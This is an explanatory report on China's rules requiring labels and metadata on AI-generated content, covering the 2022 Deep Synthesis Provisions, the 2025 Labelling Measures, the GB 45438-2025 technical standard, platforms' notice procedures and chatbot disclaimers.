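# Disclosure notices for AI-generated content on Chinese platforms

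## Deep synthesis and the first Chinese labelling duties

Chinese law requires companies to mark the text, images, audio and video that their artificial intelligence (AI) systems generate, and it requires online platforms to tell viewers when a post contains such material. A person watching a clip on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, may therefore see a line under the video saying that the content may be AI-generated. The platform must add this line under the Labelling Measures, a regulation in force since 1 September 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* includes the bilingual text of the regulation. The platform uses the words "may be" when it finds no machine-readable mark in the file but the person who uploaded it has declared that AI generated it.

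These rules impose duties on two kinds of business. A generation service, such as a chatbot or a video generator, produces AI content for the public. A distribution platform, such as Douyin or the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu, hosts what its users publish. A generation service knows what it has made, but a distribution platform has to work out where an uploaded file came from. In 2022 and 2023 Chinese regulators spelled out the duties of generation services in some detail but left much of what platforms had to do unspecified.

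The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the Chinese internet. It issued the main rules of 2022 with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which supervises telecommunications, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. These three bodies issued the Labelling Measures with the National Radio and Television Administration.

### The Deep Synthesis Provisions

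A narrower labelling duty existed before 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019), a set of rules for online audio and video services, took effect on 1 January 2020. Article 11 required services and their users to conspicuously label "non-authentic" audio and video that they made or spread using deep learning, virtual reality or similar technology. It did not cover text or still images.

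In 2019 the CAC had used the term *shendu weizao* ("deep forgery"), the Chinese word for deepfakes. Three years later the regulators widened the scope in a new regulation and replaced the term with *shendu hecheng* ("deep synthesis"), which does not suggest deceit. Deep synthesis means the use of deep learning, virtual reality and other generative algorithms to produce text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. Article 23 lists examples that go far beyond face swaps, including question-and-answer dialogue, text-to-speech, music generation, photo restoration and 3D reconstruction.

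The Deep Synthesis Provisions, which the regulators issued on 25 November 2022, took effect on 10 January 2023. Three of the articles deal with labels. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has an English translation titled *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022).

Article 16 applies to everything that people generate or edit with a deep synthesis service. The provider must use technical measures to attach a mark that does not affect use, and must keep logs. The translation uses "symbols" here and "label" in Article 17, but the original text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), uses *biaoshi* for both. Article 16 does not specify whether the mark should be visible. The Labelling Measures later cited it as the basis for marks hidden in a file's data.

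Article 17 concerns marks that people are meant to notice. Where a service might confuse or mislead the public, its provider must place a conspicuous label in a reasonable position on the content. The article lists the services it has in mind:

- dialogue and writing tools that imitate a natural person
- voice synthesis and voice imitation, and edits that significantly change a speaker's identifying features
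- generation, swapping or manipulation of faces, and manipulation of gestures, in images and video
- realistic immersive scenes
- any other service that generates content or significantly alters it

The last item is so broad that the condition about confusing the public is the main limit on the duty. A tool that sharpens an old photograph counts as deep synthesis under Article 23, but it probably does not alter the picture significantly or mislead anyone. For services outside the list, the provider need only offer a labelling function and tell users they may use it.

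Article 18 forbids any organisation or individual from using technical means to delete, alter or conceal either kind of mark. The Provisions set no fines, but Article 22 refers violations to other laws and calls for heavier penalties when the consequences are serious.

In 2023 seven government bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China issued the *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which apply to services that offer generated content to the public in mainland China. The measures added little on labelling. Article 12, in the translation hosted by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, requires providers to label images, videos and other output in accordance with the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 14 governs the content itself, requiring a provider that discovers illegal material to stop generating or transmitting it, remove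 it, retrain the model to correct the fault and report the case to the authorities.

### Official aims and the charge of state control

Chinese officials have given several reasons for labelling, and they do not all call for the same remedy. In *国家互联网信息办公室有关负责人就《网络音视频信息服务管理规定》答记者问* (2019), an official question-and-answer statement on the audio and video rules, the Cyberspace Administration of China warned that deepfakes could endanger national security, disrupt social stability and infringe people's rights. It put the audience for online video in China at 759 million. In *Regulating tech use to curb 'deepfake' risks*, a comment piece in the state newspaper China Daily, Zhang (2022) gave the plainer reason that people should not mistake synthetic content for real information.

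Two well-known cases fit that second reason. An AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble spread widely during the January 2025 earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet. A few months earlier, videos with a cloned voice of Lei Jun, the chief executive of the electronics company Xiaomi, drew more than 120 million views, according to Geopolitechs. A notice beside each post could have corrected the false impression, at least for viewers who read it.

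Fraud is harder to address with labels. Global Times, another state newspaper, described a victim in Wenzhou who lost nearly 50,000 yuan to criminals using a synthetic image of a friend's face. A criminal impersonating someone's friend will not use a tool that marks its output if one that doesn't is available, and a notice under public posts does not warn the recipient of a private message.

Critics see Chinese AI regulation as an extension of state control over speech, and much in the Deep Synthesis Provisions supports that view. Article 1 lists promoting "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official civic virtues, as one of the regulation's purposes. Article 4 requires the "correct political direction". Article 6 prohibits using deep synthesis to harm the nation's image or spread fake news. The Guardian Nigeria's *China bans 'fake news' created with AI, bots*, which covered the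 2019 rules, noted that people stretch the term "fake news" to cover anything from a mistake to a parody. Providers must also verify users' real identities, review both inputs and outputs, and report illegal or "negative" information. When the draft appeared in January 2022, the heading of one translation paired labels with content controls.

 The translation, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), comes from a project at Stanford University.

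Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged that a related text, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), aimed mainly to stop AI systems from generating content the Party finds objectionable. The Center's introduction to the draft included pornography, defamation and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power in that category. This judgment does not apply directly to labelling rules, because the draft covers what models may output and labels do not remove content.

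Tracing is the stronger link between labelling and control. A CAC official said in 2025 that the Labelling Measures address who generated a piece of content as well as what it is. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, also named tracing as one of their purposes. Investigators can use a hidden mark, together with real-name registration and stored logs, to trace a post to a person. They could already do this without the new marks. On 10 March 2025 a user surnamed Xu generated a false story about a celebrity's gambling losses with an app's AI writing feature. Police had published their findings by 14 March, and Xu received eight days' detention. The Labelling Measures were still almost six months from taking effect, so they probably make tracing easier more than they extend what police can trace.

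### An early definition of "conspicuous"

The Deep Synthesis Provisions left "conspicuous" undefined. TC260, the national standards committee for information security, made the first attempt to define it numerically in a draft guide published on 8 August 2023. Digital Policy Alert's *TC 260 Practice Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023) records that the consultation closed on 11 August and that the committee adopted the final guide on 25 August.

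According to a summary by the law firm Akin, *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards* (2023), the draft required text such as "AI-generated" to stay on display wherever AI content appeared. The text had to be in the corners of the screen and either fill at least 0.3% of the screen or be at least 20 pixels high. The final version kept both minimums for images and video, according to *Labeling of AI Generated Content New Guidelines Released in China* (2023), a post on the law firm Covington's blog, Inside Privacy.

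Because a label has to meet only one of the two minimums, area or height, it can cover much less than 0.3% of the frame. In a 1920 by 1080 frame, 0.3% is about 6,200 pixels. The six characters 人工智能生成 ("generated by artificial intelligence"), each 20 pixels square, fill only 2,400 pixels, just over 0.1% of the frame, but they meet the 20-pixel height minimum. In a 4K frame, 20 pixels is less than 1% of the picture's height, so a label could meet the guide and still be hard to read on a phone.

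For chatbots and similar interfaces, TC260's guide also allowed faint text spread across the background. It gave 90% transparency as an example of a setting that keeps the text visible but not intrusive.

### Metadata, watermarks and detection

A human-readable label is of limited use to software that has to sort millions of uploads. A platform can establish that a file came from an AI system in three main ways.

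Metadata is information about the content, stored in the same file, like the date and camera model in a digital photograph. The TC260 guide prescribed a short entry headed "AIGC" (AI-generated content) with fields for the service provider, the time and a content number. Software can read this entry immediately and unambiguously. But the entry is not part of the picture itself, so a screenshot does not preserve it, and anyone with basic editing software can delete it or write a false one.

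A digital watermark is a message hidden in the content itself. In an image, the generation service makes changes too small for people to perceive, either to the pixel values or to the frequency components that software can break the image into. A matching detector then recovers the message. The guide required hidden watermarks in images, video and audio, but not in text, and the message had to include at least the provider's name. The watermark had to be recoverable from any part of an image that covered more than half of it and measured at least 384 by 384 pixels, from any five seconds of video, and from any ten seconds of audio. These requirements applied to the original output, before anyone compressed or re-recorded it.

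Detection after the fact is the only one of the three methods that works on a file whose maker never marked it, but it is also the least certain. A program trained on real and synthetic examples looks for statistical traces of generation and returns a score. The platform must then choose a threshold, knowing that a low one will lead it to accuse people of faking genuine footage and a high one will let synthetic videos pass without a notice.

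### Files made elsewhere

Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions puts the duty to label a generated video on the company that provided the tool. The Provisions do not specify what an ordinary host must do if someone uploads the video to another company's platform without a label. Article 13 requires app stores to check the paperwork of deep synthesis apps, but not individual videos.

Article 12 of the 2019 audio and video rules required services to use technology to identify non-authentic material, stop transmitting any unlabelled item they found, and resume only after labelling it. Article 9 of the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, extended a similar duty to synthetic information in general. In DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the duty begins "where it is discovered" that such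 information lacks a mark. A service faced a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refused to correct a violation or if the violation was serious.

Neither regulation set a standard for discovery. They did not specify how accurate a platform's detector had to be, whether an uploader's word was enough, or what to write under a video when the evidence was weak. A company that searched less would discover less, and so have fewer items to label.

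The TC260 guide did not close this gap, because it required each provider to have a tool for reading the watermarks in its own service's output, which did not help a platform check a file from a competitor's service. The Chinese rules also apply to services offered in China, so companies that offered generators only abroad had no reason to add an "AIGC" entry to their files. Inside Privacy wrote in 2023 that it was uncertain how the authorities would enforce the tagging requirements against the different companies involved.

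Zhang Linghan said that the drafters of the 2025 rules gave considerable attention to uploads that lack a required label. An anonymous lawyer quoted by Geopolitechs doubted that the technology was ready. The lawyer said that metadata and watermarking were still under development, and that the division of responsibility might come to depend on whether platforms, users and regulators had reliable tools for recognising synthetic content.

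## The 2025 labelling measures and their technical standard

The Labelling Measures gave platforms a procedure that the earlier rules lacked. A platform that receives a video of unknown origin must now check it in a fixed order and word its notice according to what it finds. The four issuing bodies signed the text on 7 March 2025, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published it on 14 March. The CAC's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is an English translation of the published text.

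The Measures set out each party's duties, while a technical standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies the sizes, wording and file format of the labels. Both took effect on the same day. The prefix "GB" usually marks a mandatory national standard rather than a recommended one, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* (2025). Article 11 of the Measures requires services to comply with mandatory standards, so a generation service whose labels are too small breaches both the Measures and the standard. The Cyberspace Administration of China said it had allowed about six months before the start date because companies needed time to study the rules and build the functions.

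### Labels that people see or hear

Article 4 requires a generation service to add an explicit label, one that users can readily see or hear, if the service falls under Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. Article 17's condition that the content might confuse or mislead the public therefore still applies. An annex to the standard lists typical cases, including some that Article 17 did not name, such as text-to-image, text-to-video and music generators, again on condition that their output might mislead. The standard also treats a company as a generation service if it reaches the public through a programming interface, so a firm that rents its model to app developers may be unable to leave all the labelling to them.

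A written label must combine "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, 人工智能, with 生成 ("generated"), 合成 ("synthesised") or both. AI生成 is about the shortest label that qualifies. "Virtual presenter" would not qualify. On a literal reading, the English "AI-generated" would not either, because the standard gives the second element only in Chinese characters. Written text can instead carry a small corner mark that need only contain "AI".

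The remaining requirements in the Cyberspace Administration of China's standard depend on the medium:

| Medium | Form | Position | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words or corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible font and colour |
| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Speech or a Morse rhythm | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
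| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later frames optional | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least two seconds at normal speed |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later frames optional | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side |
| Interface | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or in the background | On display continuously, in a legible font and colour |

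The 5% rule corrects the main weakness of TC260's 2023 guide, its fixed minimum of 20 pixels. In a 4K frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels, the new minimum is 108 pixels, more than five times as high. A label that meets the 5% minimum also still meets it if a platform shrinks the video, because the label and the picture shrink in the same proportion.

For video, Article 4 requires labels in the opening frame and around the player. The standard gives measurements only for the label inside the picture.

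A service can label a recording with a rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code (short-long, short-short) instead of a spoken announcement. The CAC presented rhythm labels as cheap and easy for companies to implement. They are also brief and need no translation. But a listener who does not know Morse code, or does not know about the rule, will not learn from the beeps that the recording is AI-generated. The Measures define an explicit label as one that users can clearly perceive, which does not require that they understand it.

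At the standard's normal Chinese speech rate of about 120 to 160 characters a minute, the four syllables of a spoken "AI生成" label take between one and a half and two seconds. That adds little to a podcast but considerably lengthens a voice assistant's short answer. The standard treats each exchange with a voice assistant, customer-service line or navigation system as a separate piece of audio. A device with no screen would presumably have to label every reply aloud, while one with a screen can use interface text instead.

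Interface text is the most permissive option, and chatbots use it for their standing notices. The text must stay on display and be legible, but the standard sets no minimum size. One line at the bottom of the window can cover everything the service produces there.

A label shown beside content in an app is lost when the content is saved elsewhere, so Article 4 also requires that when a service lets users download, copy or export its output, the file must contain an explicit label that meets the requirements. An image generator can show the label beside a picture in the app, but the saved picture needs words in its edge or corner. The rule is less clear for text. The Chinese word for "copy" in Article 4, 复制, is also the usual name of the button that puts a chatbot's answer on the clipboard, but the duty applies to "files", and a copied paragraph is not obviously a file.

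### The metadata entry

Article 5 requires generation services to put an implicit label, one that users do not readily notice, in the metadata of each file they produce. Like Article 16 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, it applies whether or not the content might mislead the public. A tool that sharpens old photographs may not need a visible label, but it probably still has to add the implicit one.

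The entry must record that the content is AI-generated, who provided the service, and a number identifying the item. A binding annex to the standard fixes the format. The file needs a metadata field whose name includes "AIGC", and the field holds a single string, shown here with its values left blank:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"","ContentProducer":"","ProduceID":"",
"ReservedCode1":"","ContentPropagator":"","PropagateID":"",
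"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The string is in JSON, a common format that writes data as pairs of names and values. (The line breaks are only for the page.) Its seven fields work as follows:

- `Label` is "1" if the content is AI-generated, "2" if it may be, and "3" if a platform suspects that it is.
- `ContentProducer` is the name or code of the generation service, and `ProduceID` is the unique number that the service gave the item.
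- `ContentPropagator` and `PropagateID` are the equivalent name and number for the distribution platform.
- `ReservedCode1` and `ReservedCode2` are spaces in which the generation service and the platform, respectively, can store data that protects the content and the label against tampering.

When the generation service first writes the entry, no platform has handled the file yet, so the service also puts its own name and number in the platform's fields.

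Each file may keep only one such entry, so a platform never has to choose between conflicting ones. But if someone combines one company's synthetic pictures with another's synthetic voice, the entry can name only one of the two companies.

Under the standard, values should also consist mainly of single-byte characters (Latin letters, digits and common punctuation). A company name in Chinese characters does not fit, so a Chinese provider needs a code or a romanised name. TC260 adopted a guide to such codes on 14 March 2025, the day the CAC published the Measures, after a consultation from 23 January to 5 February. The guide covers both generation services and platforms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. Shared codes matter because the software that reads an entry usually belongs to a different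 company from the one that wrote it.

### How a platform chooses its notice

Article 6 applies to distribution platforms. A platform must offer uploaders a labelling function and remind them to declare AI-generated content. It must then work through these steps for each post:

1. Read the file's metadata. If it clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, show a notice beside the post stating that the content is AI-generated.
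2. If there is no implicit label in the metadata but the uploader has declared the content AI-generated, show a notice that it may be.
3. If there is neither an implicit label nor a declaration, but the platform detects an explicit label or other traces of generation, show a notice that the platform suspects the content is AI-generated.
4. If none of these conditions holds, publish the post without a notice.

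The fourth step is implied, since Article 6 prescribes no notice for that case. In the other three cases, the platform must also write the matching `Label` value, its own name or code, and its own number for the item into the file. Inside Privacy (2025) calls the three categories "confirmed", "possible" and "suspected".

In 2025 the regulators specified what a platform should write when its evidence is weak, which they had left open in 2022. An inspector can also now test compliance by uploading a file with a valid "AIGC" entry and seeing whether the notice appears. The earlier rules applied once a platform had discovered unlabelled material, so an inspector first had to show that it had done so.

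The third step still has the old weakness, because Article 6 does not specify how hard a platform must look for traces or how accurate its detector must be. Inside Privacy interprets the article as requiring platforms to set up detection mechanisms. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC*, written for potential customers, similarly presents detection and labelling as a legal duty of online services and offers software for both. Even if the article does require detection, a platform can buy either a sensitive detector or a lax one.

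The three notices depend on the kind of evidence the platform has, so their wording doesn't always match how likely it is that the content is AI-generated. Someone who declares "I made this with AI" almost certainly did, but the notice says only "may be" because the platform can't check. A video with AI生成 printed in its corner gets the weakest wording if the uploader doesn't declare the use of AI. Metadata leads to the most definite notice, even though it is easy to forge. If someone adds a false entry with `Label` "1" to real footage of an accident, a platform that follows Article 6 will tell viewers without qualification that the footage is AI-generated.

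### One video, with and without its metadata

Suppose that a generation service produces a 20-second portrait video measuring 1080 by 1920 pixels at 30 frames a second. The label's height must be at least 5% of the shortest side, so it must be at least 54 pixels high, or 2.8% of the picture's height. Chinese characters are roughly square, so at that height the eight-character label from the standard's own video example, 人工智能生成合成, would be about 432 pixels wide, or 40% of the picture's width. The shorter AI生成 would take up less than half of that. The label must stay at an edge or in a corner for two seconds, or 60 frames. The service may then remove it, leaving the other 18 seconds without a label in the picture.

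GEN-A also writes the metadata. With simplified names and numbers, and with the optional reserved fields empty, the entry reads:

```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"GEN-A",
"ProduceID":"A-1001","ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"GEN-A","PropagateID":"A-1001",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

The user downloads the video and posts it on a platform called PLAT-B. PLAT-B finds `Label` "1" and shows a confirmed notice. Article 10 obliges the user to declare the video as well, but the declaration does not affect the wording, because the metadata has already settled it. PLAT-B then puts itself in the platform's fields:

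```
{"AIGC":{"Label":"1","ContentProducer":"GEN-A",
"ProduceID":"A-1001","ReservedCode1":"",
"ContentPropagator":"PLAT-B","PropagateID":"B-7782",
"ReservedCode2":""}}
```

If a second user saves this file and posts it on PLAT-C, viewers there also see a confirmed notice, and PLAT-C replaces PLAT-B's name and number with its own. The entry now lists the original generator and the latest platform, but not PLAT-B. An investigator can take the number A-1001 to GEN-A and ask which account requested the video, but would need the platforms' records to learn that the video passed through PLAT-B.

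Suppose that the second user records the video from a phone screen instead of saving it. The phone creates a new file without an "AIGC" entry, so PLAT-C must go to the second step. If the user declares that the video is AI-generated, PLAT-C shows a possible notice and writes `Label` "2". If the user doesn't declare it, PLAT-C must rely on detection. The recording still shows GEN-A's label for the first two seconds, and software that reads text in images could find it. PLAT-C would then show a suspected notice and write `Label` "3". If the user trims those two seconds, only the statistical traces of generation remain, and if the detector misses them, the video appears without a notice.

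PLAT-C can fill in its own name and number for the recorded copy, but it does not know the generator's. The binding annex does not specify what a platform should enter when the generator is unknown. The copy no longer carries the number A-1001, so an investigator can trace it to its uploader on PLAT-C but cannot use the entry to reach the person who made the original.

Another gap arises when someone saves PLAT-C's copy and posts it on another platform. The file now has an implicit label, but its value is "2" or "3". On a literal reading, none of the first three steps applies. The first requires metadata that clearly identifies the content as AI-generated, which these values do not do, and the second and third require that the platform find no implicit label. The sensible course is to repeat the earlier platform's wording, and the three values suggest that the drafters expected this, but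 Article 6 does not state it explicitly.

### Output without a visible label

Many legitimate users, such as poster designers and film editors, want images or footage without a visible label. Article 9 lets a generation service supply output without an explicit label if the user asks for it. The service must first set out the user's labelling duty and responsibility in the user agreement, and it must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months.

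The exception covers only explicit labels. Article 5 still applies, so the file should keep its metadata entry, and a platform that receives the file with that entry intact should still show a confirmed notice. The CAC said it included the exception to meet industry needs, and that a user who obtains output without an explicit label must declare the output and add a label before publishing it.

Article 9 therefore moves the duty to add a visible label from a company that the CAC supervises to a user it may not know about. The article does not restrict who may request an unlabelled file or for what purpose, and it does not require the service to check what happens to the file. The main safeguard is the log of these requests, but if a deceptive video surfaces in the eighth month after its creation, the service may already have lawfully deleted the record of who requested it.

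Under the CAC's measures, if other state rules govern labelling in a particular activity, such as news publishing or film production, those rules prevail.

### Duties of users and app stores

Article 10 requires people who publish AI-generated content to declare it and use the platform's labelling function. Labels may not be "maliciously deleted, altered, fabricated, or concealed", as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The article also prohibits providing tools or services for these acts and harming other people's lawful rights through improper labelling.

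The ban in the Measures is both wider and narrower than the one in Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions. It adds forgery and makes those who sell removal tools liable. Its clause on improper labelling could also cover someone who marks a rival's genuine video as synthetic. But it also adds the word "maliciously", which the Measures do not define. Someone who cuts off a label while cropping a picture to fit a profile frame probably has not acted maliciously, and neither has the operator of a messaging app that drops metadata when it compresses a file.

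Article 7 gives app stores a smaller role. When reviewing a new app, the store must ask whether it offers AI generation and, if it does, check the developer's labelling materials. The store need not test the app's output. Article 8 requires services to explain their labelling methods in the user agreement. Article 12 requires them to submit labelling materials when they register an algorithm or undergo a security assessment, and to share label information to help combat crime.

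OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a newsletter analysis, observes that the framework makes someone liable at every layer of the supply chain. Article 13 of the Measures directs the internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities to handle violations under existing laws and regulations, and the Measures set no penalties of their own. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (November 2026), a study of misinformation laws, also notes that sanctions may come from other applicable laws.

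The reason is probably the document's legal rank. The CAC describes the Measures as a "normative document" that fills in the detail of earlier regulations, and under China's Administrative Penalty Law such documents cannot create penalties. An authority that wants to fine a platform must find a penalty in another law or regulation. One possibility is the fine in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Measures cite as part of their legal basis. The size of the penalty may therefore depend more on which older regulation the authority uses than on which article of the Measures the company has broken.

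### What companies may leave out

The regulators made it optional to use digital watermarks, hidden marks in text, or security data such as digital signatures. Article 5 encourages watermarks, and the standard permits but does not require them. TC260's 2023 guide was stricter and prescribed hidden watermarks for images, video and audio.

The CAC did not make hidden marks in text or watermarks in multimedia files compulsory. In a question-and-answer statement, it explained that these were still technically difficult or might raise companies' costs, and described the general aim as improving safety at reasonable cost.

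It is harder to hide a mark in text than in an image. A picture has millions of pixel values that can carry the mark, but a sentence has only a few dozen words, and a change to any of them is visible and may alter the meaning. A paragraph pasted into a post also has no file to hold metadata. Most AI-generated text therefore reaches platforms without a machine-readable mark. When a platform checks for metadata, the first step under Article 6, it finds nothing and must rely on the user's declaration or its own detector.

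For images and video, the argument rests more on cost and coordination. In 2023 TC260 thought watermarks practical enough to prescribe, though only in non-binding guidance. But to read them, a platform would need the matching detector for every generator whose files it might receive, whereas any program can read a metadata entry in a common format. The regulators chose metadata because it works across companies, although watermarks survive copying better. In the example above, a robust watermark might have let PLAT-C identify the screen recording as GEN-A's work, if PLAT-C could read it.

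The third omission affects forgery. A digital signature is a value that a company computes from some data with a secret key. Others can check the value with a matching public key but cannot produce a valid one themselves. If GEN-A signed its entries, a forger could not write a convincing entry in GEN-A's name. The standard allows companies to put such data in the reserved fields and gives an example of a value for `ReservedCode1`, which it describes as a digital signature made with a hash algorithm. (A hash algorithm turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint.)

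The example consists of 40 hexadecimal digits, or 160 bits, which is a typical length for an older type of hash and shorter than the signatures that common schemes produce. A plain hash involves no secret, so a forger who changes the entry can compute a new hash. The example also covers only the metadata. Even if it were a true signature, someone could copy the complete signed entry from a synthetic video into a genuine one, and the signature would still be valid.

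### TC260's practice guides

TC260 addressed this loophole in one of six practice guides that it adopted on 28 August 2025, four days before the Measures took effect. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) lists their subjects as metadata in text, image, audio and video files, the security of that metadata, and a framework for detection. Companies could read drafts from 24 June, but the consultation lasted less than two weeks. Those that waited for the final versions had almost no time to use them. Unlike GB 45438-2025, the guides are advice on how to comply.

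The security guide describes two mechanisms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*. Digital signatures establish who wrote the label and whether anyone has changed it. Hashes and content fingerprints bind the label to a particular picture or recording, so a label moved to another file no longer matches. The guide defines a JSON format for this information, "SecurityData", in which the type and version fields are mandatory and the bindings are optional. It allows for both data that anyone can verify and data that only some parties can verify. This distinction matters for Article 6 because a platform can check a competitor's signature only if the competitor has made it publicly verifiable.

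The guides for individual media specify where in a file the "AIGC" entry goes, which the standard had left open. For images, TC260 chose XMP, an existing system for storing metadata in many kinds of file. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* records instructions for JPEG, PNG, GIF, TIFF, WebP and HEIF files, with a sample program in Python. The guide also allows alternatives such as the comment field in a photograph's EXIF data, where cameras store their settings. These alternatives make labelling easier for generation services, but platforms have to check several places before concluding that a file has no entry.

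The video guide gives methods for six formats, including MP4 and MOV, and uses XMP for others. Its examples use the free programs ffmpeg and exiftool, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Video Content*. A small company can therefore add a compliant entry to a video without buying software, which supports the CAC's claim that metadata is cheap, though the same programs can also delete the entry. The text guide covers documents rather than pasted text. Its draft included formats such as PDF and OOXML, the format of modern Microsoft Office files, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text*.

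The sixth guide supports the third step of Article 6. It recommends how to design, develop, apply and test detectors for text, images, audio and video, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 closed consultation on Guidelines for Detecting AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. This gives platforms a common method, but Article 6 sets no binding level of accuracy, and the guide cannot set one because it is only a recommendation.

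### No sign of a revision in 2026

GB 45438 appears to have stayed the same through 2026. TC260's working group on AI security met in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, and a report of the meeting, Sina's *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (2026), mentions no revision of the standard. The report is a repost by an account on Sina's news site, so it is weak evidence that the group did not discuss one. The group discussed a mandatory standard for the security of AI agents and voted to move six guidance documents towards public consultation. These cover AI use in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, published in November, still describes the 2025 Measures as China's labelling rules.

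*AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线* (2026), a commentary by Zhang Xiaowen on the state portal China.com.cn, gives different figures from the standard. It describes requirements that short-video platforms put into effect on 14 June, under which the words "AI生成" had to appear within the first three seconds and measure at least 5% of the picture's width. The standard requires a label that appears in the opening frame, lasts at least two seconds and has a height of at least 5% of the picture's shortest side. If the commentary's figure refers to the height of the text, the two rules set the same minimum size for a portrait video, whose width is its shortest side. For a landscape video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the minimum is 96 pixels under the commentary's version and 54 under the standard. The commentary attributes its figures to the CAC's special requirements for short videos and does not mention an amendment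 to GB 45438.

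## Standing notices in chatbots

A chatbot provider can meet its duty to label text by displaying a single fixed notice. Under Article 4 of the Labelling Measures, which appears in Chinese in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *9月起施行！网信办发布AI生成合成内容标识办法*, generation services may either put a label at the start, end or middle of the text or place a prominent notice in the interface or around the text. An annex to the technical standard, GB 45438-2025, gives samples of such standing notices, but it is informative, so companies can choose other designs.

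This choice is open to the developers of all the large Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and Zhipu AI's Qingyan.

### Wording on the screen

Some notices appeared before the law required them. On 27 March 2025, two weeks after the CAC published the Measures, *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) described a user surnamed Li who asked a well-known AI app for travel advice. Li noticed a new line under the answer, which the article translates as "This AI-generated response serves for reference only. Please verify information carefully." The article does not name the app.

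DeepSeek announced its labels when the Measures took effect. According to Gizmochina's *DeepSeek now slaps AI labels on all content* (2025), visible labels could be the words "AI-generated", audio announcements or graphics, and hidden ones would go into the technical data. That list probably reflects the regulation more than the chatbot, since DeepSeek's *Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 27 March 2026, describe the output as text, tables and code, which would leave little for an audio announcement to label. Section 5.3 of the terms confirms that the company has added labels "within the platform" to remind users that the content is AI-generated, but does not give their wording or position.

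Qingyan displays the notice "AI-generated" and adds a disclaimer to text that users copy, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (3 September 2025). These details come from an AI-written summary box, so they are weaker evidence than a page from Zhipu would be. The box also has a standing notice, "AI generated, for reference only".

For Qwen, the relevant contract is Tongyi's *通义用户服务协议* (2025), dated 21 March 2025. The same operator registered the Qwen app under the name Tongyi, according to Qwen's *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*. The agreement warns that answers may be inaccurate or offensive and asks users to check important information. It does not describe an on-screen label. The duty to explain labelling methods in the user agreement took effect only in September 2025, with the rest of the Measures.

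### Copied text and exported files

The standing notice at the bottom of a chatbot's screen is part of the interface, so someone who opens a conversation exported as a PDF will not see it. The exported file therefore needs its own explicit label and metadata entry.

It is harder to say whether copied text needs a notice, because a paragraph on the clipboard may not count as a file. Qingyan reportedly adds the disclaimer anyway. In copied computer code, the added sentence can stop the program from running unless the chatbot formats it as a comment. The person who pastes the text can also easily delete the disclaimer.

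DeepSeek's terms require anyone who publishes its output to verify it and to indicate clearly that AI generated it. They also forbid users to delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels. This ban is stricter than Article 10 of the Measures, which prohibits only "malicious" deletion. But someone who copies an answer from beneath a standing notice has probably not deleted anything, because the notice was not part of the answer. The duty to label the published text therefore matters more than the ban on removal.

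Tongyi's agreement has a narrower rule, which requires publishers to mark "non-authentic" audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality. The rule uses the wording of the 2019 audio and video rules. Posting a written answer from the chatbot would not breach this clause, but Article 10 has required users to declare such posts since September 2025.

DeepSeek also lets users share a conversation by link. The link opens a page that DeepSeek controls, so the company can display its standing notice there too. The notice would be lost if the user copied the text instead.

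### "Made by AI" and "may be wrong"

The line that Li saw combines a statement of the answer's origin ("AI-generated") with a reminder to check its accuracy ("please verify"). The labelling rules require only the statement of origin, so a chatbot that displayed only "AI生成" ("AI-generated") would comply, while one that displayed only "for reference only" would breach them.

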